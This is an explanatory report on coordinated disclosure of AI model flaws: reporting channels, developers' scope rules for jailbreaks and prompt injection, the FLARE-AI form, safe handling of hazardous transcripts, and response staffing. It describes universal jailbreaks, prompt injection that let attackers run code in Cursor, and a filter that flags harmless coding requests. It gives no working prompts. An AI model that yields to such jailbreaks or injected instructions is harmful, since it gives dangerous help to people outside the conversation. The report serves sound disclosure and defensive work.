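# Coordinated disclosure of flaws in AI models: reporting channels, response staffing and the risk of early publication

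## How coordinated disclosure works and what counts as a flaw in an AI model

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing only after they have had time to act. It comes from software security, where outsiders have long found weaknesses that a product's makers missed. Outsiders now find flaws in AI models too. A user, academic or hobbyist who finds a way to make a chatbot do something its developer meant to prevent has to decide whether to tell the developer, publish the finding or tell nobody. Much of the software procedure also works for AI models, but some of it relies on assumptions about bugs and patches that do not hold for them.

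### Between secrecy and full disclosure

CVD is a compromise in an old argument over whether to keep flaws secret or publish them in full, and CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* sets out the reasons on each side. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between finders and software vendors since 1988.) People who favoured secrecy hoped that attackers would never learn of a weakness if nobody described it. Some vendors also wanted to avoid bad press. People who favoured full disclosure published everything, usually with working attack code and sometimes without warning the vendor. They believed that customers had a right to know what they were buying, that public pressure would get flaws fixed, and that other researchers needed the details to check a claim.

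The argument is hard to settle with numbers because weaknesses that people kept secret are missing from the record. CVD borrows from both camps by keeping a flaw secret for as long as a fix reasonably takes and then publishing it. Written models of the process appeared in 2002 and 2004. By 2017, when CERT/CC published *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, most vendors and researchers in traditional computing had settled on giving the vendor some time before publication.

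Two international standards now describe the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology* (2020), covers dealings between a vendor and the people who report vulnerabilities to it. ISO/IEC 30111, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), covers how the vendor handles those reports internally. Both are being revised, and the drafts, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes* and *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, extend beyond vendors to anyone who handles or discloses vulnerabilities.

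### From discovery to publication

Suppose a student notices that changing one digit in the web address of her library's loans page shows her another reader's loans. The library bought the software from a small company. The following paragraphs describe how such a case ordinarily proceeds and what duties the standards and CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* assign to each party.

At the discovery stage, only the student, as the finder, has a duty. She should limit harm to others while investigating, which here means stopping after viewing one stranger's record. She needs no credentials, since under ISO/IEC 29147 a reporter can be an amateur, a company or a government, and need not be the first to notice the flaw.

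The finder then reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. ISO/IEC 29147 requires a vendor's disclosure policy to include a preferred contact mechanism, and ISO/IEC 30111 recommends that the vendor's response team run a single entry point, typically an e-mail address or a web form. If she can't locate one, or nobody answers, she can go to a coordinator, a third party that relays reports.

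The vendor then acknowledges the report, which tells the reporter that a person has her message but doesn't commit the vendor to agreeing with her. After that, the response team has to keep in touch promptly and with some understanding of what reporters want. CERT/CC advises vendors to presume benevolence, because someone who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably wants the risk reduced.

Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and who must act on it. Many reports fail triage because they leave out a step or describe something the vendor already knows. The same engineers have limited time to handle the valid reports, so the vendor ranks them, often using a severity score. The response team passes each valid report to the division responsible for the product and shares the details only with people who need them.

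While that division works on the fix, the vendor has a duty to provide a patch or at least a workaround. Its internal policy should include a target schedule and safeguards against premature disclosure, which means publishing usable details before those affected can protect themselves. The student must also keep the matter private for an agreed period, called an embargo, and confirm that the fix works. Many finders also set a disclosure deadline, after which they will publish whether or not the fix is ready.

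After the company releases a corrected version, the library has to install it. CERT/CC calls the library the deployer and lists deployment as the last phase, after publication, because a deployer can't install a patch it hasn't heard of. If the vendor runs the service on its own machines, the order is reversed, and the vendor corrects the service before telling the public.

Flaws are normally published in an advisory, which identifies the affected product, the impact and the remedy, and may credit the finder. The vendor, the finder and any coordinator can each issue one. CERT/CC summarizes the whole process as everyone involved repeatedly asking what they should do about the flaw and who else needs to know. The case is over when they have nothing left to do and no one else to inform.

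### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard, incident

The library case is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone can exploit to cause harm. CERT/CC and ISO/IEC both tie the word to a breach of security policy, written or unwritten. The CVE programme, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that the American non-profit MITRE manages, has a stricter definition that requires a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that someone reads data they shouldn't, alters it, or makes the service unavailable.

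Many problems with AI models involve neither an attack nor a data leak. For example, a model that sorts job applications might mark down people who took a career break. This is a flaw, meaning any condition or behaviour that breaks an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The term covers all vulnerabilities, as well as many problems that are not vulnerabilities.

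"Hazard" is an alternative to "flaw" for some of these problems. In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) reserve "vulnerability" for security and propose "hazard" for safety, meaning unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the design. They chose a separate word because security staff already use "flaw" for their own problems. They also think that a vulnerability is present from the day someone builds it in, while a hazard may emerge years later as expectations of acceptable output change.

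An incident is an event, such as an applicant losing an interview because of a flaw in the sorting model. The flaw has been there since the model's release. Disclosure mostly aims to get flaws reported before they cause incidents.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards (some writers say "safeguard bypass"). For example, if a developer has restricted a cooking assistant to food, a prompt that gets it to review one film is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, so the same assistant will discuss football, tax returns and whatever else the user asks about.

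Under the definitions of Sidhpurwala and colleagues, whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability or a hazard seems to depend on the model's output. If the model reveals information that could do widespread damage and is not generally public, they count it as a loss of confidentiality and hence a security matter. Merely offensive output would be a hazard. They admit that the line blurs. The distinction is awkward for a finder, since the same prompt might produce both kinds of output. This is one reason to prefer the broad word "flaw" when reporting and leave the sorting to the people who do triage.

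### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

The student's trick with the loans page works every time, but model flaws often appear only some of the time. Say a finder gets the cooking assistant to talk about football in 3 of 20 attempts. If the true rate is 15 per cent, a member of staff who tries the prompt five times has about a 44 per cent chance of seeing nothing and closing the report. It takes 19 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. A useful report therefore needs a count of attempts as well as a transcript.

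What counts as a flaw also depends on how much failure is normal. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, and that a report of one missed message is worth very little. A report is worth a lot if it describes an easy, repeatable way to get any message through. By contrast, a developer would find some outputs unacceptable even once.

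AI models from different developers often share weaknesses, whereas rival conventional programs rarely share a bug unless they share a component. For example, if someone changes one detail in a famous riddle, several companies' chatbots may all give the famous answer, which is now wrong. CERT/CC encountered a more general case when it published a note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. All such classifiers are vulnerable to inputs altered to cause a misclassification. CERT/CC could not say whom to notify, because the people who devised the method had deployed nothing and there was no list of products that used it.

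A fix may not last, either. Suppose the developer trains the cooking assistant to stop slipping into French when asked about cassoulet. It may then do so when asked about ratatouille, or the original flaw may return in the next version of the model. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warned in an early analysis that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, while costing money or reducing performance. The same analysis said that attacks on such systems tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory because of obstacles such as varied lighting, noisy data transmission and redundant sensors. That claim has held up less well, since a person typing into a chat window faces none of these obstacles.

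The last difference is that there may be no written description of what the model is supposed to do. If a reader can view a stranger's loans, that is clearly a flaw even without a specification. But if a translation assistant softens a rude remark, one user will report it as a flaw and another will be grateful. Without a statement of intended behavior, the developer can accept or reject the report as it pleases.

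### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee set out to solve this last problem. Cattell comes from AI Village, a community of security researchers who work on AI, and the other two from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They observed that people harmed by models had mostly complained after the damage was done, through social media, the press and the courts. CVD offered them little, because bias and similar faults fell outside the definition of a vulnerability. It also offered weak protection against a vendor that rejected a report. Someone who finds a software flaw can publish a rejected report for others to check, but the vendor of a hosted model may be the only party able to verify the claim.

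The proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure starts from the model card, a document that describes a model and its uses. The vendor would extend the card to cover the whole system and state the system's intent and scope. Intent is what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible. Scope is mainly a list of the known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix within the next year. A flaw is then behaviour that departs from the card.

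One of their sample cards, for a malware detector, lists a promised false negative rate of 0.1 for each customer with more than 100 devices. Since that rate allows the detector to miss one virus in ten, a customer of that size who reports a single missed virus has not found a flaw, but one who shows that the detector misses three in ten has.

The finder submits sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor checks that the samples show what the report claims, then decides whether the behaviour violates the model card. It may reject the report as out of scope, as intended behaviour or as statistically unsound, for instance because the finder picked unrepresentative samples. The finder can then appeal to an independent panel, which may ask to see the vendor's own data in confidence. Once the vendor or the panel accepts a flaw, an automated system keeps the samples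 and reruns them on later versions of the model, which helps to catch flaws that reappear.

The obvious weakness is that the vendor writes the model card. Cattell and colleagues would accept a scope statement that rules out all reports of prompt injection (planted text that redirects a model) for a language model with no protections. A vendor could considerably reduce the reports it has to handle this way. To counter this, a "common use" clause brings any widespread use of a general-purpose model into scope, even if the vendor never intended it. But they leave the threshold for "widespread" blank, and they concede that model cards have no standard form. The framework looks strongest where a developer has publicly promised in writing that certain safeguards will hold, because a jailbreak then contradicts that promise.

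### Three kinds of repair

Developers usually fix ordinary software by replacing a file, changing a setting or correcting a line of code. A language model has no such line to correct because its behaviour comes from its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. A developer who receives a valid report about a model can respond in three ways.

A developer can put a filter around the model, which is a second program that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Cattell and colleagues describe a language model that is capable of hate speech, paired with a detector that stops the hate speech from reaching anyone. The model still has the flaw, but the system as a whole no longer shows it. Filters are relatively quick to add because they leave the model unchanged, but they make mistakes of their own. For example, a filter that blocks the word "match" to keep a cooking assistant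 from discussing football will also block a question about using a match to light a gas ring.

Unlike a filter, retraining changes the model's weights, so the model itself behaves differently. It generally takes longer, and the developer has to check that nothing else got worse.

The remaining option is to withdraw access: switch off a feature, close an account, return less information or take the model offline. An early case involved an e-mail filter made by the security company Proofpoint. Outsiders could use the scores it gave to messages to build a copy of the filter and study it for weaknesses. The remedy was to limit the information the service returned. Withdrawal is the most reliable of the three options if it goes far enough, but every legitimate user also loses whatever is withdrawn.

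All three are open to a developer that hosts its model, because users reach the model over the internet and the developer has, in effect, one copy to change. A new filter can protect everyone within hours. CERT/CC reports that online software services can likewise often fix a vulnerability for most customers quickly. But users usually can't see which version of a hosted model they have, and once the developer has made a change, nobody outside can reproduce the flaw. The developer can therefore fix a flaw without telling anyone, leaving the finder with no proof that it existed.

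An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can retrain it and publish a better version, but can't recall the old copies, which keep working. A filter protects only the people who choose to run it. Household devices that need new firmware or physical replacement pose a roughly similar problem, and CERT/CC says such fixes can't be expected to happen quickly, if at all. There may never be a time when all users of an open-weight model are safe and a flaw can be published without harm. For systems that vendors can't properly patch, CSET advised aiming disclosures at users and their security staff as well as at vendors, because users and their staff have to decide how to respond.

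## Where a finder can send a report, and what developers refuse

Suppose a teacher discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets a popular chatbot past its safeguards on several unrelated subjects, some of them dangerous. She has saved the transcripts and wants the developer to fix the problem, but she doesn't know anyone who works there. To report this jailbreak, she needs an address to write to and a developer that accepts such reports. Nearly all large developers have an address, but many refuse reports of jailbreaks.

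### How many AI companies take reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting addresses at 264 companies. They took the names from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI-related categories, which cover developers of large models, makers of AI applications and suppliers of training tools. They excluded firms that had only put a chatbot on their website. They searched bug bounty platforms, the web and a collection of security.txt files (files on companies' websites that give a contact for security reports), then checked each company's own site.

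Researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the 264 companies, or 36 per cent. Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, which pays finders for valid reports within a stated scope, and 16 per cent took reports under published rules without paying. The remaining 21 companies gave an e-mail address or similar contact and little else. Ten companies ran private programmes, whose scope only invited researchers could see.

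Only 18 per cent of the companies mentioned AI problems in their policies. Tripadvisor was the first, in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bounty.

Companies that develop models did better than the rest. Of these, 48 per cent mentioned AI and only 8 per cent had no channel. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68 per cent had no channel, though Piao and colleagues think attackers may also find those products harder to reach. The teacher will therefore probably find somewhere to send a report, but someone who finds a flaw in a smaller company's product is less likely to.

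The team may have missed a few contacts, but they expect a finder would miss them too. A bigger limitation is that the policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their arrangements since.

### What the policies accept and refuse

A company that mentions AI in its policy usually lists the kinds of flaw it will or won't consider. Piao and colleagues counted these entries, and the main ones are below.

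| Kind of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user isn't authorized to take | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

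So few policies mention AI that 3 acceptances out of 11 can't support a reliable percentage. Still, companies clearly prefer reports of flaws that would count as a breach in any software. If a prompt makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's orders, the shop has a data breach, and every policy in the table that covers data access accepts the report. Most companies will call it a jailbreak and decline the report if a similar prompt only makes the chatbot swear. The teacher's transcripts contain nobody's private data, so hers is the kind of report most companies decline, however serious the chatbot's answers are.

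Companies gave several reasons for refusing reports. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five said finders' results weren't reproducible, four accepted the risk as low and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who types it, and that complete mitigation may be impossible. OpenAI said that a model's problems aren't isolated and can't be fixed directly.

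Some of these reasons are better than others. Finders can help with reproducibility by including statistics on how often the undesirable output appears, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends. Google's point about sessions is a good reason to refuse reports of swearing but a poor one for dangerous instructions, because the people those instructions put at risk are outside the conversation. The impossibility of a complete fix is a reason not to promise one, but it doesn't explain why a developer wouldn't want to receive reports of jailbreaks.

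### Scope at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cursor

In August 2025 OpenAI was one of eight companies that Piao and colleagues described as offering a "back channel", meaning that the bounty paid nothing for AI problems but finders could report them through a separate route such as a web form. By March 2026 OpenAI had opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older security bounty. According to Infosecurity Magazine, finders who access data or functions beyond their permissions should report to the security programme, while the safety programme takes certain kinds of abuse and safety problems.

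The safety programme still doesn't take most jailbreaks. OpenAI excludes ways round its content policy that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact, such as jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could easily find with a search engine. It may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific, practical remedy.

OpenAI runs private campaigns on some dangerous subjects, which researchers must apply to join, as ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* noted. The biology campaign is now permanent. OpenAI accepts universal jailbreaks through it for GPT-5.6 and later models, and testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July 2026. If the teacher's jailbreak works on biological questions, this programme is the natural place to report it, once OpenAI has accepted her application.

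Anthropic has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information related to biological threats, according to its help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), dated 16 March. It also runs a model safety bounty on HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes, for universal jailbreaks that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters around the model. Another HackerOne programme covers cyber jailbreaks in its model Fable 5. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its old disclosure programme for ordinary security flaws to new reports and sent finders to its public bug bounty.

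One stated aim of the model safety bounty is to encourage finders to report publicly circulating jailbreaks through a single central channel. But a newcomer has to choose among at least three routes for reporting a jailbreak, depending on its subject and which safeguard failed, and a universal jailbreak may well fit more than one.

Google divides reports by type of attack. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found four categories of prompt attack on Google's reporting form in January 2026, three of them in scope for the company's vulnerability programme. Google sent violations of its content rules to separate channels. It explains its refusals more openly than most companies do, and Piao and colleagues counted it among nine "active supporters" that encourage AI reports and explain their rules, even though it turned jailbreaks away.

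Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a much less detailed policy when Piao and colleagues read it, with nothing about AI and no alternative route for reporting AI flaws. Yet Cursor had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine through prompt injection, so it evidently did act on some AI reports, though a finder couldn't have known that from the policy. Cursor can run on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so someone who jailbreaks Claude inside Cursor has to work out which of the two companies can fix it. Piao and colleagues suggest that application makers either forward such reports or name the models they use and point finders to the right policy.

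If a company doesn't say whether it accepts AI reports, a finder can still try sending one. Seven companies in the sample refused them outright. One of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, called its exclusion of language-model applications temporary.

### Twelve reporting forms compared

A finder who has picked a recipient then has to fill in a reporting form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Two were at OpenAI, and Anthropic and Google had one each. Three were at the security bodies CERT/CC, MITRE and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. The other five were at organisations that collect AI incidents and flaws, including the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms. Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The security researchers among them tried early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they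 had already found.

The team identified five problems from the comparison, the most basic being that many AI researchers they spoke to had not heard of the reporting forms at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fewer still knew of CERT/CC or CISA. Those who found a form were often unsure what would happen next, including whether they could publish later or stay anonymous. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Anonymity protects a finder who fears retaliation, but it also means that nobody can write back to ask about a step missing from the report.

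Reporting systems also differ in scope, with some accepting only vulnerabilities and others only incidents that have already caused harm. They use different vocabularies too, so a report filed with one is hard to adapt for another. For example, the AI Incident Database uses an existing published list of harms, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, wrote its own.

The forms also range in length from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's, but a longer form doesn't necessarily collect more useful answers. Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its exact version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, because laws vary by location. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Recipients also wanted to know whether a flaw was already public, which affects how urgent it is, but only the CERT/CC and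 Google forms collect that.

Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers pass the reports they receive to competitors whose models may share the flaw. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, had guidance for finders whose evidence is child sexual abuse material.

The field counts are good evidence that the forms are inconsistent. This inconsistency plausibly discourages people from reporting, but the only evidence for that is what the experts said, and nobody has counted the reports that finders gave up on. The comparison is also partly out of date, because the Anthropic form, one of the three that allowed anonymity, belonged to the programme that closed in May 2026.

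### One form for several recipients

The same team built its own form, also called FLARE-AI, to connect the existing systems without replacing them. Anyone can use it to report a flaw in any AI system. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't let them continue with an ordinary report.

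The other two answers sort the report into one of four types: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The teacher knows of no harm so far but can see how a criminal would use her jailbreak, so hers is a vulnerability report. She then sees only the questions relevant to that type. Six fields are required, and a finder can fill in up to 30. Someone who isn't sure which version of a model she used can answer "unknown".

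The software turns her answers into a file that other organisations' systems can read, and suggests recipients. These include the developer if she has named a particular model, and may also include coordinators and incident databases. She chooses who gets the report, and can also download it and send it herself. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced FLARE-AI as a working demonstration on 1 July 2026, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. At the time, it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. If the teacher selected any other organisation, the tool produced a file and a list of places to send it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle software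 vulnerabilities. Specialists there review each report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies.

The teacher could therefore have used FLARE-AI in July, but she would have been wise to check who had received her report and to file with the developer as well. It is still unclear whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker fixes. Longpre and colleagues tested whether people could fill in the form and fixed the parts that confused them, but left those effects for later research.

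### Sending dangerous material safely

The teacher's transcripts contain answers the developer tried to keep its model from giving. Sending them to the wrong person could cause some of the harm she wants to prevent.

A finder should use an encrypted channel, so that nobody can read the report in transit. FLARE-AI's design specifies encryption for all its communications, and the sites of large developers and bounty platforms normally encrypt what a user types into a form. E-mail is weaker because its encryption often ends at the mail server, and the message may then sit for years in an inbox that several people can open. If e-mail is the only option, the finder can ask for the recipient's public key and encrypt the message with it, or start with a short note that describes the problem but leaves out the transcripts.

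A finder also needs to know who will receive her report. A security.txt file helps because it sits on the developer's own website. Anthropic's file links to its submission form and disclosure policy and gives an expiry date of 31 December 2026, so a finder can see that somebody has kept it up to date. An address copied from an old forum post offers no such assurance. When a bounty company runs the form, its staff may read the report before the developer does. That may be acceptable, but the finder should know it before she attaches anything hazardous.

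Even within the right organisation, few people need to see the worst outputs. Under FLARE-AI's design, developers would get the full technical details, while incident databases would get only the information fit for the public. FLARE-AI's team acknowledge that any central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is a good reason not to store the reports. The teacher can also limit exposure by sending only as much output as she needs to prove her point. She doesn't need to collect twenty answers if two show that the safeguard failed.

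Some material is illegal to possess, whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues discuss child sexual abuse material, which image and video models can generate. Saving it as evidence or attaching it to a report may be a crime. Child safety specialists recommended splitting such a report in two. The finder would send the evidence to a body such as the American National Center for Missing & Exploited Children or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, following its instructions, and file a separate report without the material to record that the risk exists and which model is affected.

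FLARE-AI is stricter and stops the ordinary report altogether. This keeps illegal files out of the system, but the developer won't learn of the problem from FLARE-AI. Google directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content. Most of the other sites don't warn finders before they upload a file.

### When the only route is an inbox or a public post

A general inbox meets almost none of these requirements. The teacher's message may land among password problems and billing complaints. The first person to open it isn't trained to handle a hazardous transcript and doesn't know who should receive it. Nothing has prompted the teacher to give the model's version or the number of attempts, so an engineer who eventually gets the message may fail to reproduce the result. Several inboxes aren't much better. Developers often have two or three for different kinds of report, according to Longpre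 and colleagues, and finders confuse them.

A formal policy also helps a finder who is waiting for a reply. Piao and colleagues found that 65 per cent of the policies that mention AI included a commitment on how the company would respond, compared with 31 per cent of those that don't. Someone who writes to a contact address with no policy usually doesn't know how long to wait before concluding that her report has been lost.

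Many finders post jailbreaks on social media instead. Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of finding a proper channel, though some finders surely also enjoy the audience. Posting requires no account on a bounty platform and no decision about scope. But a post also reaches people who want to misuse the jailbreak, and the right person at the developer may not see it. If the post omits the technique for safety, the developer has too little to work with, but if it includes the technique, the developer has to respond while others are already trying it.

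### Should developers accept every jailbreak?

Developers have a reasonable case for refusing most jailbreak reports. Jailbreaks are plentiful, and a small change of wording can produce a new one. Security researchers who advised Longpre and colleagues worried that reports differing only slightly in their prompts or outputs could flood a shared system. Most jailbreaks also do little harm, as when a user persuades a chatbot to insult him. Piao and colleagues make a comparison with spell-checkers, whose makers nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of abusive letters. Checking reports of minor jailbreaks also leaves engineers less time for serious ones.

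This is a good reason to turn away reports of rude replies, but the same rules can also exclude serious cases. Under its case-by-case exception, OpenAI asks for a specific, practical remedy. A jailbreak that works across many subjects may not have one, because the developer might need to retrain the model or build a new filter. Reports of deeper weaknesses could therefore be less likely to qualify.

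The reporting channels also leave out some subjects. Suppose the teacher's jailbreak gets detailed help with defrauding pensioners but fails on biology and hacking. Neither OpenAI's biology programme nor Anthropic's public form covers it. OpenAI might still consider her report, because it excludes only jailbreaks without demonstrable impact, but she won't know until someone replies. That requirement also gives her a reason to produce more of the answers, since that is the surest way to prove they are dangerous.

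Piao and colleagues matched 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The comparison is rough, because the database depends heavily on press coverage and misinformation attracts a lot of it. Also, an incident isn't necessarily a flaw that a developer could have fixed. The team recommend that companies at least track trends in these problems and provide a way to report them, but stop short of saying that bounties should cover them.

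Under that recommendation, a developer would decide which reports to read separately from which to pay for. Scope rules tend to combine the two decisions. A developer could keep its bounty for universal jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects and still give everyone else a secure form, stating plainly that most reports will earn nothing. The eight companies with back channels had done something like this by August 2025, though some offered only an e-mail address. Such an arrangement would give the teacher somewhere to send her transcripts, provided the developer also employs people to read them.

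## Staffing the response: from the arrival of a report to a fix

Suppose the teacher has sent her transcripts through a developer's secure form. Her jailbreak works on several dangerous subjects, so the developer needs people with different skills to handle the report. If any of them is missing or too busy, the response will be delayed.

### The work one report creates

| Task | What staff do | Skills |
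|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Open the report, reply, and limit who can see hazardous attachments | Judging urgency, handling dangerous material |
| Reproduce | Run the prompts many times on the right version of the model and count the successes | Prompting models, basic statistics |
| Rate | Decide how much harm the answers could do | Knowledge of the subject, such as biology or hacking |
| Find the owner | Work out which team or company can change the part that failed | Knowing how the product fits together |
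| Repair and test | Add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw a feature, then check that harmless requests still work | Machine-learning engineering |
| Answer the finder | Explain the decision and agree when she may publish | Clear writing, tact, some law |

Reproducing a jailbreak can take longer than reproducing a software bug, because it may work only some of the time. The cooking assistant's football talk needed 19 attempts. If each of five subjects needs as many, staff have to run the teacher's prompt 95 times. A script can send the prompts, but somebody still has to judge whether the answers are dangerous or only sound dangerous.

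That judgement often calls for a specialist. An engineer who is good at prompting models usually can't tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. A biologist needs to review the biology transcripts, and someone from computer security needs to review any hacking transcripts.

Finding the owner is harder than in ordinary software because, as CSET notes, a model's flaws are often harder to pin down. The cause of the teacher's jailbreak might lie in the filter, the training or both, and a different team may be responsible for each. Every finding also has to compete with engineers' existing priorities, and somebody must retest the product after the fix, as HackerOne's chief executive points out in TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings*.

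Testing a repair includes checking what else it changed. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new filter for its model Fable 5 to stop one reported jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Staff had to measure both effects before they could decide whether the added protection justified flagging more harmless requests.

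### Why a shortage looks like silence

Suppose the developer has plenty of people to read reports but only one biologist, who is on leave. Staff reproduce the teacher's jailbreak on the first day, then wait two weeks for the biologist to rate it. The teacher gets only an automatic receipt. She would get the same if nobody had opened her report, if staff had tried the prompt five times and given up, if engineers had spent the two weeks building a filter, or even if the developer had fixed the problem and forgotten to tell her.

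Silence is weak evidence that a developer doesn't care, but the finder has no better evidence and may decide to publish. A short message each time the report reaches a new stage would help a great deal. It takes only a few minutes to write, but the person who should write it is often already behind on their work.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a jailbreak report that received only an automated reply. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety research non-profit MATS, e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address that the company's bounty rules gave for problems with its models. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the report went unread or stalled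 at a later stage.

### An illustrative queue

If a team can handle μ reports a day and an average of λ arrive, the mean time from a report's arrival until an analyst finishes with it is 1/(μ − λ) days. In an invented example, three analysts together can handle 12 reports a day, so the mean time is 1/(12 − λ) days.

| Arrivals a day | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/(12 − 10) | Half a day on average |
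| 11.5 | 1/(12 − 11.5) | 2 days on average |
| 15 | 15 − 12 | Backlog grows by 3 reports a day |

A 15 per cent rise in arrivals, from 10 to 11.5, quadruples the average wait because reports arrive unevenly. Analysts can't save free time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, and a team with almost no spare capacity takes a long time to clear the backlog from each busy spell.

At 15 arrivals a day the formula no longer applies, because the backlog keeps growing. After 30 working days it reaches 90 reports, and a new report waits 90/12 = 7.5 working days before an analyst opens it. If arrivals then fell back to 10 a day, the team would cut the backlog by 2 reports a day and clear it in nine weeks. If arrivals stayed at 15 and the developer hired a fourth, equally fast analyst, the team would cut the backlog by one report a day and clear it in 18 weeks.

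The formula assumes that reports arrive at random around a steady average, that most are quick to handle while a few take very long, and that analysts take them in order of arrival. It also treats the three analysts as one person working three times as fast. If each analyst instead handles separate reports at four a day, the averages change little, to about 0.6 and 2.1 days. The steady average is the least realistic assumption, since the release of a new model probably brings a burst of reports. The example also covers only the analysts' work, not repairs, which form a separate queue with different people and probably longer waits.

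Invalid reports make the wait longer for everyone. Suppose the increase from 10 to 15 reports a day comes entirely from invalid reports. People who find real flaws send no more reports than before, but after six weeks they wait 7.5 days. Even if an invalid report takes half the usual time, the five extra reports take as much work as 2.5 ordinary ones, so the team faces 12.5 reports' worth of work a day with capacity for 12. Analysts would have to dismiss each invalid report in less than 40 per cent of the usual time to keep up.

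The example may also make hiring look too easy. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) rejects the common view that triage is repetitive and hard to get wrong, and that its problems can be fixed by adding people. A new analyst has to learn what a real flaw looks like, usually from colleagues who would otherwise be clearing the backlog.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's remedies

Barton-Cooper's co-author, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release. Gleave has personal contacts at those companies, and they listen to him, but they still dispute how serious his findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Both men have had to approach people they knew to reach the right team, which most finders can't do.

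Barton-Cooper and Gleave mostly blame missing channels, broad non-disclosure agreements and developers' habit of grading reports by private rules. They say little about staff beyond mentioning under-resourced teams as one possible reason developers don't answer reports. They also suggest fear of lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence, so a developer might prefer not to acknowledge a jailbreak. This is possible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that any developer left a report unanswered for this reason, and a shortage of staff would also explain the lack of a reply.

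One proposal is that developers' non-disclosure agreements should now cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let finders describe their work in general terms once a fix exists or a set period has passed. Finders should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw.

Developers should publish the rules they use to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for a subject expert to apply them. Ideally, a finder could appeal a grade to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how often it did so.

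Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, rather than run as one- or two-month campaigns on narrow topics. Developers should also regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged such an agreement among its members, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish how much they use it.

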